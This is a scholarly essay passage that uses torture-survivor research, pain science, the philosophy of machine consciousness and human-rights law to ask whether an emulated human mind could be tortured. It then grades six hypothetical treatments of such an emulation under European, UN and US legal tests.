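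Survivors who found "cruel, inhuman and degrading" treatment more distressing also rated their torture as worse overall, but their distress at physical torture was not linked to that rating. Cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment raised the risk of PTSD by 71 per cent, while physical torture was not linked to PTSD. Prisoners of war had 2.8 times the risk of PTSD of people detained by their own state, possibly because they were more afraid of dying.

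Başoğlu's "cruel, inhuman and degrading" category included forced stress positions, extreme temperatures, hunger and thirst. These all work through the body, and many could be physical torture on Melzer's definition, so the headline finding doesn't show that mental methods hurt more than physical ones. The lack of a link with physical torture may also be due to a ceiling effect. If nearly everybody rates beatings and shocks close to 4, those ratings can't explain why some people found the whole experience worse than others did.

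Başoğlu concluded that treaties should stop distinguishing torture from other ill-treatment. The findings support treating isolation and threats as possible torture, but not abolishing the distinction, because everyone in the sample was a torture survivor. The studies included nobody who had only spent a night in an overcrowded cell or been slapped once by a police officer, so they don't show that all ill-treatment is as bad as torture.

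### Later studies

Other researchers have reached conflicting results, partly because they group the methods differently.

*Classifying the torture experiences of refugees living in the U.S.* (Hooberman, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2007) found that rape was the only type of torture with its own link to psychological symptoms. *The Mental Health Effects of Torture Trauma and Its Severity* (Kira, Ashby and colleagues, 2013) found that sexual torture and witnessing the torture or killing of others predicted PTSD, but that torture overall did not predict it after adjustment for other traumas. However, 126 of the 326 participants were relatives of torture victims, not direct victims. *Predicting the mental health and functioning of torture survivors* (Song, Subica and colleagues, 2018) found that survivors of more types of torture had worse PTSD and anxiety, which suggests that the amount of torture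 matters more than Başoğlu's figures imply.

*The profile and psychological effects of torture of Palestinians* (Sehwail, Rasras and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent comparison. It covers 100 Palestinians whom Israel detained after 7 October 2023 and later released. The former detainees reported a median of 29 methods each and rated the psychological impact of each method from 0 to 4. Not knowing the date and time had the highest average, 2.9. Strangulation scored 2.83, but suspension scored only 2.04 and gunshot wounds 1.71.

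These ratings are striking because the courier also lost track of time. But "psychological impact" is narrower than how much something hurt, and a prisoner may find a gunshot wound agonising yet be haunted by something else. As a group, deprivation methods scored higher than physical ones, but they included lack of food, water and sleep, which also affects the body. Non-physical methods such as threats and solitary confinement scored almost exactly the same as physical ones. The researchers contacted 281 people, and many of those who declined feared that Israeli forces would arrest or harass them again, so the most frightened former detainees may be missing.

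*After torture, everything changed* reports interviews with survivors living in Norway, all of whom said that psychological torture had been harder to endure than physical torture. One recalled men with covered heads walking slowly round until they picked a prisoner, who never came back. The waiting prisoners feared for their lives even though no one was touching them. A mind without a body could have that fear only if it could die.

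### Isolation

Research on solitary confinement is more relevant to the courier because guards can isolate a prisoner without beating him. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier analysis in which isolated prisoners had more anxiety, depression, psychotic symptoms and hostility than other prisoners. The differences were about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small to moderate. Another analysis, of isolation for administrative reasons only, found more anxiety but no effect on psychosis or self-harm.

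A study of 134,188 people in New York's jails found that the odds of self-harm were about ten times higher among those who had been put in isolation as a punishment. Some of this difference may reflect which prisoners are isolated. Giguère and colleagues calculate that prisoners with a mental disorder have 1.23 times the usual odds of receiving this punishment, perhaps because guards mistake symptoms for disobedience. That increase is too small to explain the tenfold difference by itself, but isolated prisoners may differ from others in other ways that researchers did not measure.

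The modest average effects of isolation in these prisoners are a poor guide to total sensory deprivation during an interrogation. The prisoners typically spent about 23 hours a day in a cell, with an hour out for exercise and washing. They could see, hear guards and feel a bed, and usually nobody was demanding a name before letting them out. These differences weaken the argument a government lawyer could make from the averages, that isolation is unpleasant but well short of torture.

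### Scoring a torturing environment

Pau Pérez-Sales has tried to turn the idea of a torturing environment into a practical scale. Its main section has eight blocks, each covering a target of attack, such as the need for security, physical integrity or personal identity. *Beyond torture checklists* (Pérez-Sales, González-Rubio et al., 2021) used the scale to assess 201 torture survivors from the Basque Country. Spanish security forces had held most of them for only a few days, without outside contact. Coercive interrogation scored highest, with a median of about 10 out of 16, while the median for extreme pain was zero.

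The courier's treatment would score on sensory deprivation, solitary confinement and induced helplessness, and a court could use the scale to check that it had not overlooked any of what the officers did. But the court could not use the score to determine whether the suffering was severe. The researchers say explicitly that the scale does not measure suffering and should not be used to compare victims. The scale's reliability also varied between blocks of questions. On an index where 1 would mean that the questions in a block were perfectly consistent with one another, the block on identity scored 0.72 and the one on fear only 0.44.

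### Judging pain from a comfortable chair

*What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), by Loran Nordgren and colleagues, reports four experiments on how people judge interrogation methods. Participants who were experiencing a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely than other participants to call that method torture or consider it unethical.

The difference could mean that people in pain exaggerate, that comfortable people underestimate, or both. McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue that people tend to underestimate how bad pain, hunger and fear are when they aren't feeling them. Judges seldom feel any of these while writing a judgment, so on this argument the law takes too narrow a view of torture. If the argument is right, people are bad at the kind of imagining that Judge Fitzmaurice asked of his readers in 1978.

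No judge has ever been without a body. A judge in the courier's case could spend an hour in a dark, silent room, but would still feel the chair and know that someone would open the door. The experiments are a good reason not to dismiss the courier's claim just because darkness and silence sound mild, but they don't show how much a judge should correct an estimate of severity, or even that the correction should always be upwards. A judge might imagine being paralysed and unable to breathe, and attribute to the courier a panic it never felt.

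### What carries over to an emulation

Two further omissions limit what a court could conclude from the survivor research. Başoğlu's 2007 study excluded anyone with a past or present psychotic illness, so it may have missed people whom isolation had harmed most. It also missed everyone who died under torture, and physical methods probably caused most of those deaths. These omissions distort the comparison between mental and physical methods in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

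PTSD is also a poor measure of how much people suffered during torture. Some of the Turkish activists went through extreme torture without developing it. For Article 1 of the UN treaty, the distress ratings are better evidence, despite their ceiling.

If a faithful emulation can suffer at all, helplessness should distress it as it does a human, because that distress depends on what a person perceives, expects and can do about the situation. A threat that terrified the human courier should therefore terrify the emulated courier about as much, as long as the emulation still has something to lose. The survivor studies also give a court good reason to reject the argument that suffering without physical pain must be mild.

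The survivors who rated isolation 3.5 out of 4 had bodies, and most had also been beaten, so their rating may not show how severely isolation would affect the emulated courier. Their ratings for cold, hunger and forced standing don't apply to a mind that can't feel cold, go hungry or stand, and sleep deprivation would matter only if the emulation still needed sleep. Even fear may depend partly on a pounding heart and stress hormones, which the emulation's builders might have left out. The courier might therefore be less frightened in the dark than a human prisoner, or it might be worse off because it had no heartbeat or breathing to notice.

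## Could a mind without a body suffer severely?

A missing heartbeat would matter to the courier only if the courier could feel anything, and neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether it could. Medical cases show that suffering and bodily damage don't always occur together, even in human beings. Some people are in pain without an injury, and a few feel pain that doesn't distress them. But all of these patients have living brains, which an emulation would lack.

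### Pain without an injury

The International Association for the Study of Pain, a professional body for researchers and doctors, defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Because resemblance is enough, someone whose tissues are unharmed can be in pain. An emulation has no tissue, but it could still meet this definition if it could feel.

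Amputees are the most familiar example. *Altered bodily perceptions in chronic neuropathic pain conditions* cites a review of 15 studies in which 76 to 87 per cent of amputees had felt pain in the missing limb at some time. The pain cannot come from the missing limb itself, though damaged nerves in the stump may cause some of it.

People born without a limb sometimes feel a phantom one too. *Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators* cites postal surveys in which 8 to 18 per cent did, and estimates elsewhere are at least 20 per cent. *Mapping the Invisible Hand* (Longo, Long and Haggard, 2012) points out that these phantoms can't depend on remembering the limb. They may come from the way the brain is organised at birth, or from watching other people's bodies. According to *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals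 Born without a Hand*, magnetic pulses to the brain made one person born without hands feel movement in a phantom hand, but produced no phantom in four other people who were born without a limb and had never felt a phantom.

*Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees* reports that people born without a limb seem to have phantom pain only rarely. Phantom limbs in these people show that a brain can produce the feeling of a body part it never had, but they are weak evidence that it can produce pain there.

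The courier is more like an ordinary amputee, because its builders copied the brain of somebody who had a body. Even without a simulated body, it might feel a phantom one, which might hurt even if nobody sent the courier pain signals.

### Pain that doesn't matter

In 1928 the doctors Schilder and Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and never pulled her arm away with any force. She had pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients recognise pain as pain but it does not seem to matter to them. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about thirty reported cases. *Pain suffering and the self* describes six patients who did not flinch from painful stimuli or threatening gestures, five of whom also did not react to spoken threats.

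Researchers disagree about which damage causes asymbolia. Many suspected the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the six patients' injuries often spread beyond it and that nobody had replicated the finding. The patient in that paper had lost much of the insula on both sides and still found pain upsetting. Thirty cases is very few, but they suggest that detecting pain and minding it are separate brain processes, and an emulation might copy the first without the second. A log showing that officers had sent the courier pain signals would therefore not prove by itself that the courier suffered.

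### Life in a paralysed body

Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a brainstem stroke. Many can communicate only by moving their eyes. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) report in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that patients rate their quality of life higher than carers and relatives expect.

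*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 patients in which 72 per cent said they were happy and 82 per cent were satisfied with their personal relationships. Yet 58 per cent would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7 per cent wished for euthanasia. A separate study followed 39 patients for six years, and nearly three-quarters reported that their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. Such surveys miss patients who have died or can't communicate, so patients as a whole probably fare somewhat worse than these results suggest.

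Observers can also miss real suffering. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 per cent of 51 patients reported pain, and most of them had not told the staff. A judge should therefore be wary of assuming that a helpless mind is in agony or that a quiet one is comfortable.

The government could cite these patients to argue that people adapt to extreme helplessness. But the patients can still see, hear and usually feel their bodies, and most of the people around them are trying to help. The courier had lost all of its surroundings, and the only people it could reach were using that loss against it.

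### Is pain in a simulated body physical?

Suppose the courier did have a simulated body, and its captors sent the signals that a burned hand would send. The pain would seem to be in the hand, and the emulated brain would process it as a human brain processes a burn. There is a good argument for calling this pain physical, since we don't call an amputee's pain in a phantom foot merely "mental". The opposing argument is that no flesh is involved, only a program changing its state.

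A court applying Article 1 of the UN treaty need not decide whether the suffering is physical or mental, because the article covers both. The distinction would matter more under American law, which requires prolonged harm only for mental suffering, so a prosecutor there would have a strong reason to call the burn physical. Melzer's definition would also make the burn physical torture if the pain was severe.

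### Why an emulation might feel what a person would

Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, roughly, is the state that injury normally causes and that makes a creature distressed, distracted and desperate for it to stop. If a program had a state with all the same causes and effects, that state would be pain, whatever the program ran on. Computational functionalism holds that carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mental state. A faithful emulation would carry out the brain's computation, but a program that only imitated the courier's letters probably would not.

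In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for when we aren't sure whether a virtual animal can suffer. Under this principle, we should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). He applied the same thinking to people in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, where he called a suffering human emulation "as bad as a human suffering".

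This is sensible advice for a laboratory, which could easily give a virtual mouse virtual painkillers. But a reason for caution is not evidence that the mouse feels anything, and Sandberg told the same interviewer that there would be "no easy way to prove it". A prosecutor would need such evidence to prove that the courier suffered.

Bradley and Saad (2025) also take a cautious approach in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine Emma, an emulation built from the scans of thousands of volunteers, whose thinking is at first too disordered for her to have beliefs or desires. As emulations come to work more like normal human brains, the experts in the story find it harder to doubt that the emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad hold that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. The courier would easily pass that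 test, but the test requires much less than proof.

Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have also used a more ambitious argument, the philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

1. Take a person who is looking at a red apple. Replace one neuron with a silicon chip that does the same job, then another, until the whole brain is silicon. Neighbouring stages differ by no more than a tenth of the brain, and the person behaves normally throughout.
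2. Suppose that the silicon brain nevertheless has a very different experience, and the apple looks green to it.
3. The colour must then have changed somewhere in the series, between two neighbouring stages.
4. Engineers could switch a single brain back and forth between those two stages, and the apple would flip between red and green.
5. The person wouldn't notice. The switch preserves everything the brain does, so they would go on saying that they saw a red apple.
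6. It is very hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change. The supposition in step 2 is therefore probably false.

If agony replaces redness in this argument, it suggests that a silicon copy of a person in agony would not be having a pleasant experience. But Saad and Bradley conclude only that *if* the digital system is conscious, its experiences are similar to the human's. The copy might still have no experiences. Chalmers argues against that possibility by imagining a person whose experience slowly fades to nothing while they insist that everything is as vivid as ever. Like the first argument, this one relies on the intuition that a rational person could not be so wrong about their own mind.

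The argument also rules out only large differences, because a person might well fail to notice a small one. That is enough for Saad and Bradley, who want to prevent suffering in digital minds, but it makes a severity threshold harder for a court to apply. An emulation might suffer slightly less or slightly more than a human in the same position, and in a borderline case that difference could decide whether its suffering met the threshold.

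The comparison is even weaker for an emulation built without a body. Saad and Bradley apply the argument only to systems that a series of small changes, each preserving function, could connect to a normally functioning human. No normally functioning human lacks hormones or a heartbeat, so the argument gives little guidance about what such an emulation would feel.

### Why it might feel nothing

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the first step in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. Some neurons apparently fire to clear their metabolic waste, so he thinks a perfect silicon substitute would need a silicon metabolism too. A defender could reply that the chip only has to fire at the right moments, which it could do by calculating how much waste would have built up. Experiments could help settle whether that is close enough, but nobody has replaced enough of a brain to do so.

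Seth also argues that simulating something does not bring it into existence. A simulated rainstorm, for example, makes nothing wet. A simulated brain, however detailed, would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which is what the two sides dispute. The argument is a good reason not to assume that an emulation must feel, but it doesn't show that an emulation can't. A simulated calculator really adds, and the rainstorm example doesn't establish whether suffering is more like rain or addition in this respect.

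*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) makes a similar point about chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. If consciousness depends on biochemistry, digital computers will fail to produce it for the same reason that simulated chloroplasts fail to photosynthesize. The paper leaves open whether consciousness depends on biochemistry.

Seth makes his positive case at greater length in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues that the brain constantly predicts the state of the body so that it can keep heart rate, blood oxygen and much else within safe limits, and that emotions are what these predictions feel like. That would explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas seeing a coffee cup mostly doesn't. Even single cells stay alive by continually rebuilding themselves, which no computer does. Seth concludes that a machine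 could be conscious only if it were also "in some relevant sense alive".

This theory is especially damaging to the courier's claim because it ties suffering to the body more closely than any other part of experience. An emulation that had thoughts but no stake in staying alive might have nothing that felt bad. But Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) contrasts him with Solms, who also emphasises how brains model themselves and the world to survive but disagrees about whether an artificial system doing the same could be conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

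Other recent work sets different requirements. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) requires a system to make and repair its own predictive model out of its own metabolism. The courier would not meet this requirement because technicians maintain its server, but it is unclear why a mind that somebody else repairs should be unable to feel. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) considers a less demanding possibility, that consciousness needs the brain's style of computation, in which processes at every scale, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, affect one another. Some future hardware might work that way without being alive, so on this view, whether the courier could be conscious would depend heavily on the kind of computer it ran on.

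The strongest recent reply to the biological views is Klatzmann and Doerig's *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), which asks whether living tissue matters because of what it does or because of what it is. If it matters because it does something no computer can, scientists can test the idea, but nobody has yet identified a feature that is both unique to biology and necessary for consciousness. If it matters only because of what it is, no experiment could confirm this. For example, if surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with a chip that processes information identically, the patient would still say they were conscious and would pass every test.

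Researchers put electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported simple visual experiences. We accept that the patient saw something because the patient said so. Anyone who thinks only living tissue can support experience has to wonder whether such reports are true, however consistent they are.

Klatzmann and Doerig concede that an untestable view could still be correct, so they have not shown that emulations feel. But their argument implies that the government's experts could never show that the courier pleaded without feeling anything. The courier's experts would have much the same problem, since the government could accept every observation about how the emulation works and still deny that it felt anything.

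In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved elsewhere with quite different chemistry, and that it would be strange if only creatures made like us were conscious. Once we allow some variety in materials, he thinks, the burden of proof falls on anyone who excludes silicon. This seems right, though an alien would presumably be alive, so Seth could accept that aliens are conscious and still deny that the courier is.

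### Minds that anyone could copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests another reason to treat emulations differently. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he considers the possibility that quantum physics prevents anyone from perfectly copying a living brain, whereas a digital emulation is easy to copy. Aaronson opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, so he would treat deleting the last copy of an emulation as murder. If a backup exists, deleting one copy seems to him "at worst like property damage".

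Aaronson counts it as an advantage that this rule leaves out experience, so nobody has to decide whether emulations are conscious. That omission is a serious limitation when the question is torture. The captors who restored Monday's backup would have destroyed very little that was irreplaceable, even if the courier had felt everything they did on Tuesday. Aaronson was writing about deletion and did not offer the rule as a complete account of cruelty. Copying may change how bad it is to lose a mind, but it is no reason to think the mind suffers less while running.

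### What the experts believe

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts in early 2025 how likely it is that various kinds of computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The experts gave brain simulations the highest estimates, with a median of 88 per cent and a mean of 81.3 per cent. The median for machine learning systems, the kind behind today's chatbots, was 70 per cent.

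Those figures, which a lawyer for the courier would certainly quote, need to be read with care. According to the survey report, the sample probably included too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important. Functionalism is less dominant among philosophers of mind. In a 2020 survey, about 36 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards it, more than chose any rival view but well short of a majority. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 70 per cent expected conscious AI by 2100, but that question was not about emulations. None of these figures is an estimate of how much an emulation could suffer, since a mind might be conscious and feel very little.

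### Fear without a heartbeat

An emulated courier with a full simulated body would have a simulated heart that raced when officers threatened it, and its brain would receive the same alarm signals as a human's. If emulations can feel, there would be little reason to expect its fear to be milder than a human's. It is harder to judge whether an emulation with no input at all could suffer as severely.

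In the 1880s the psychologist William James proposed that fear is the feeling of one's own bodily reactions, so that we are afraid because we tremble. If he was entirely right, a mind that received no bodily signals could not be afraid. Seth's theory is less strict, because it ties emotion to the brain's best guess about the body, which can continue when the signals stop. An emulated brain might still feel a pounding heart, just as an amputee can still feel a missing foot.

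The table is informed guesswork, because nobody can remove all of a person's bodily signals and then ask how they feel. It assumes the emulation faithfully copies a human brain but has no simulated body.

| Kind of suffering | Probable role of the body | Without any bodily signals |
|---|---|---|
| Panic at suffocating | Central: the chest strains and carbon dioxide builds up | Probably absent, unless someone imitates the signals |
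| Hunger, cold, nausea | Central | Probably absent |
| Fear of deletion, or for a relative | Partial: a racing heart and stress hormones add to a frightening belief | Probably present, perhaps weaker |
| Loneliness and grief | Partial | Probably present |
| Shame at betraying a friend | Smaller: it depends mainly on memory and beliefs about oneself | Probably present |
| Disorientation | The body normally gives a sense of place and time | Possibly worse |

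Locked-in patients can't run, cry out or clench their fists, but they still report happiness and distress, so emotion doesn't require movement. Most can still feel their hearts beating, however, so their reports don't show whether emotion requires sensation. The asymbolia patients who ignored spoken threats had normally functioning bodies, which suggests that a body is not enough for fear. The brain must also treat a threat as something that matters, and an emulation could lack that capacity even with an excellent simulated body.

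Losing the body might not make suffering milder. Seth argues that a brain reduces the gap between what it expects and what it senses partly by acting on the body. An emulated brain that expected a breath and never felt one might be unable to close that gap. Seth doubts that ordinary software would feel anything, but if it did, the experience could be dreadful.

The body also gives people relief. A frightened prisoner can breathe slowly, rock back and forth or cry, and someone in extreme distress may faint when falling blood pressure leaves the brain short of blood. A mind with no circulation could not faint this way, so unless its builders gave it that limit or another, its terror could continue at full strength past the point where a human prisoner would have lost consciousness.

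## How would the treatment of an emulated mind be graded?

No court has ruled on the treatment of an emulated mind, so anyone grading it has to reason from rules that judges made for human prisoners. The European Court of Human Rights would start from its usual factors: how long the treatment lasted, its physical or mental effects, and the victim's sex, age and state of health. All of these need adapting for an emulation, especially duration, because an emulation can experience days in a few minutes.

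### Clock time or subjective time?

Suppose the courier runs at 480 times human speed. It then experiences twenty days in each hour of clock time, and an officer who takes a fifteen-minute break leaves it alone for what it experiences as five days. Bradley and Saad imagine a much faster emulation, Emma, who goes through about ten million subjective years of testing in just under two years of clock time. At that rate, she would experience more than five centuries in an hour.

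Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) raise the same problem for punishment in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether an emulation sentenced to four years in prison should serve four years by the clock, which could feel like thousands of years to a fast mind, or four subjective years, which could be over in a couple of days. They formulate the principle that subjective duration is what counts wherever the length of an experience matters in its own right.

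They don't argue for this principle, but the UN's 15-day limit on solitary confinement suggests an argument. If guards measured the limit by the clock, they could isolate the courier for nearly twenty subjective years without exceeding it. With an emulation that ran 480 times slower than a human, they would exceed the limit on the sixteenth day, when the prisoner had experienced only about 45 minutes alone. A rule against long isolation makes sense for these prisoners only if it is measured in subjective time.

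Subjective time also differs from how long the prisoner thinks it has been. People held in darkness lose track of time, so the courier's figure of eleven days could be wrong. A court would do better to multiply the clock time by the running speed recorded in the log.

Not everyone accepts that subjective time matters. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen considers two theories and argues that no existing account of felt duration makes it plausible that a pain gets worse just by feeling longer.

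According to the first theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts race ahead of events, as drivers report after a crash. Mogensen replies that faster thoughts don't themselves make a pain worse. According to the second, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames make an event feel longer. He grants that extra frames might make pain worse if each were a short burst of pain followed by an unconscious gap, because more bursts would fill more of the hour. But then what matters is how much clock time the pain fills, which limits the effect. If the bursts normally filled half of our waking time, closing every gap could only double the pain. For an hour to become 480 times as bad, they would have to fill just 1/480 of ordinary waking life.

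In the usual argument against Mogensen's view, scientists record all of a woman's brain activity and replay her life on computers at different speeds. One replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but they feel the same from the inside, so her pains seem equally bad every time. Mogensen denies that they are, though he grants that if they were, subjective duration would be a plausible explanation. His view has the awkward consequence that we would have to tell the fast copy its toothache hardly mattered, even though it would beg for relief in the same words and for the same reasons as the slow one.

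A court could leave that dispute open in an isolation case, because subjective time is the better measure of isolation even if Mogensen is right about pain. He is discussing pain of a fixed intensity, and he accepts that changes in a person's thinking can make pain more intense. Prolonged sensory deprivation, by contrast, generally produces apathy, then worsening disorientation and confusion, and finally delusions and hallucinations, according to the UN Human Rights Council report. A human would be nowhere near the end of that sequence after an hour in a dark room, but a faithful emulation running at 480 times human speed could reach it within the hour, because its deterioration would depend on subjective time.

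### Effects without a ceiling

Interrogators who want information from a human have to stop before they kill the person. The emulated courier's captors might not face this limit. The courier may be unable to faint, and if its captors have a backup, they cannot lose what the courier knows.

Interrogators could also stop the courier getting used to anything. Emma's makers find that she does her best office work when she believes she has just had a nap and is back from a nice holiday, so they keep returning her to that state. Interrogators could keep returning the courier to its first minute of terror in the same way, and it would never remember more than one minute of it. If the courier was the same person throughout, a court should add the minutes together, even though nobody remembers a long ordeal.

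Some emulations might have built-in safeguards that humans lack, such as a cap on the strength of pain signals or an automatic shutdown when distress passes a certain level. If officers disabled such a safeguard before an interrogation, that would be strong evidence of how much suffering they expected to cause.

The absence of physical effects shouldn't count against the courier. A simulated body shows bruises or a racing pulse only if someone programmed it to, so their absence may reflect the builders' priorities more than the courier's condition. A grader would learn more from whether the courier could still follow a thought, recognise a friend's name or want anything except for the treatment to stop.

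### Sex, age and health

The European Court considers sex, age and health because the same treatment can affect two people very differently. An emulation of a woman would have her memories and fears. If guards threatened the emulation with rape, a court would have no good reason to treat the threat as less serious because its body was simulated.

An emulation has at least three ages: the age of the person scanned, the time since the emulation was started, and the subjective time it has run. Engineers might scan a man of forty and run the emulation for thirty subjective years in less than a week. Counting only the time since it was started would wrongly class him as an infant. Courts protect children because their minds are immature and old people because they are frail, so the emulation's maturity and frailty are what matter. Subjective age is a reasonable guide to frailty. In Bradley and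 Saad's story, Emma's hardware doesn't wear out, but her performance drops sharply once she has run for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset.

Health would mean how well the emulation works. A poor scan might leave it with gaps in its memory or panic attacks the original never had. Emma passes through a stage that resembles dreaming or psychosis. An emulation in that condition would need the same care from its jailers as a mentally ill prisoner, even if a software fault caused the illness.

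### Dependence on the operator

Chomanski compares an emulation's dependence on other people to that of a very small child. Unlike the child, the emulation may have an adult's abilities and stay this dependent for its entire existence. Adults sometimes choose to trust other people with their lives, for instance when they board a plane, but nobody can ask an emulation for its consent before creating it.

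The comparison with children should settle when mistreatment reaches the minimum level of severity. An emulated prisoner that relies on its guards for everything it sees and hears is more vulnerable than anyone in ordinary custody, so almost any deliberate mistreatment would reach that minimum.

Dependence is harder to use in deciding whether treatment was torture, because all emulations are dependent to some degree. Chomanski's discussion of exit options helps distinguish those degrees. He proposes that emulations could pay competing firms to protect them, or choose their citizenship, so that they could leave anyone who treated them badly. A prisoner that knows a judge may move it to another server tonight can still hope, whereas the courier knew it had nobody else to turn to, and its captors relied on that.

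So dependence should count towards severity to the extent that the prisoner was aware of it and the captors exploited it. An emulation that believed it lived in an ordinary house would be as helpless as the courier, but its helplessness wouldn't frighten it.

### Six cases

The table grades six cases under three tests: the European Court's requirement of "very serious and cruel suffering", the definition in Melzer's 2020 report, and the United States torture statute. No tribunal has decided a case like any of these, so the grades are inferences from existing law.

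In each case, officers acting for a state want a name from the courier and deliberately treat it this way. The courier is legally a person and can feel, and the American statute covers the officers. In the third and fourth cases, the courier has a simulated body and runs at human speed, and the pain lasts for an hour.

| Treatment | European Court | 2020 UN report | United States statute |
|---|---|---|---|
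| 1. Total isolation for 20 subjective days, in one hour of clock time | Probably inhuman; torture is arguable | Torture | Torture only if the mental harm was prolonged |
| 2. Threat to torment a copy unless the courier talks | Inhuman if brief; possibly torture if kept up for days | Torture if the fear was severe | Probably not torture |
| 3. Severe pain signals sent to a simulated body | Torture | Torture | Torture if the pain counts as physical |
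| 4. The same, then restoration from backup | Torture | Torture | Torture if the pain counts as physical; otherwise almost certainly not |
| 5. Painless rewriting of personality | Probably not torture, but at least degrading | Torture if the change was profound | Torture if the change was harmful |
| 6. Unannounced one-month pause, with no experience | Not torture; perhaps degrading | Probably not torture | Not torture |

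### Isolation and threats

In the first case, the European Court could consider torture only if it counted time as the courier experienced it. The courier spent an hour in the dark by the clock, which might be degrading but little more. It experienced that hour as twenty days, nearly twice as long as in the original example. This strengthens its claim, but the Court's 2018 rulings on isolated CIA prisoners still point towards inhuman treatment rather than torture.

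Melzer's definition is easier to satisfy, because the suffering only has to be severe. He counts suffering as intended if the officers could reasonably have foreseen it, so they couldn't defend themselves by saying that they sped the courier up only to save time.

The American statute covers sensory deprivation, but only if the mental harm was prolonged. Suppose the courier broke down on the third day and had not recovered by the twentieth. That is seventeen days of its own time, but 51 minutes by the clock. A defence lawyer would argue that 51 minutes is not prolonged, and that a criminal court should resolve any doubt in the defendant's favour. The prosecution would have a much stronger case if the courier was still unwell after the deprivation ended.

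In the second case, how frightening the threat is depends partly on when the officers make the copy. If they made it last week, it has had a separate life since then and is something like a twin. If they make it after the threat, both emulations will remember hearing it, so the courier, while listening, can't rule out being the one who wakes up in pain.

In *Gäfgen*, a ten-minute threat of pain counted as inhuman treatment, and a European court would probably treat a short threat to a copy the same way. Melzer lists threats against a prisoner's relatives, friends and fellow inmates among the common ways to induce fear. He also lists "impossible choices" that make victims take part in their own torture. The courier faces such a choice because it must either betray somebody or send a copy, which it may regard as itself, to be tortured. Melzer warns that prolonged fear can be more agonising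 than the feared event. But emulations might disagree about their copies, and one that regarded them as strangers might feel only pity, so the court would need evidence of what the courier felt.

American lawyers could mostly avoid the question of whether the copy is the same person, because the statute covers threats against the victim and against others. The claim would probably still fail, because there might be no prolonged harm if the courier gave up the name within minutes and the officers dropped the threat.

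If the officers carried out the threat, the copy would be a victim too, and its treatment would fall under the third case.

### Pain, with and without a backup

Deliberately inflicting an hour of severe pain on a human prisoner to get information would be torture under all three tests. Doing the same to the courier should also count as torture under the European Court's test and the UN definition, and the courier's inability to faint strengthens the case.

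Under the American statute, the prosecutor would have to prove prolonged harm unless the court accepted that pain in a simulated hand is physical.

The case would be less certain if the officers had run the courier faster. At 480 times human speed, the courier would experience eight minutes of pain in one second of clock time. A judge persuaded by Mogensen might count that as one second of pain, which is much harder to call torture. Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, the judge would count all eight minutes. This seems the safer rule for courts, because under the other one interrogators could make their conduct legally less serious by running the emulation faster.

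Restoring the courier from backup does not change the European or UN grade, because the hour was just as agonising. Perez-Sales offers two criteria that conflict here. He treats harm as worse if it is permanent, and the restored courier carries no trace of it. He also treats harm as worse if the method makes it hard to detect, and the officers have erased the memory of the main witness, the courier. The second criterion should weigh more, because the officers restored the courier to protect themselves and did nothing to relieve the one who suffered.

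In American law, restoring the mind from a backup made before the torture matters only if the pain was mental. Mental pain must cause prolonged harm to count as torture, and the restoration would make that harm almost impossible to prove. Deleting the tortured copy might also count as killing. Bradley and Saad think that a person may survive losing some memories, but that deleting a whole copy destroys somebody.

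### Rewriting and pausing

The tests differ most on the fifth case, because the courier feels nothing. The European Court's formula requires suffering, so the Court is unlikely to find torture. It would still almost certainly find a breach of Article 3 for degrading treatment, since rewriting a prisoner's loyalties is far more degrading than a slap.

Melzer, who accepts mental harm without felt suffering, would call the rewriting torture if the change was profound. Perez-Sales is more cautious. He thinks that if torture means coercion and breaking the will, painless interference with the brain may be either torture or lesser ill-treatment. The American statute could also apply if the prosecutor proved that the permanent change harmed the courier.

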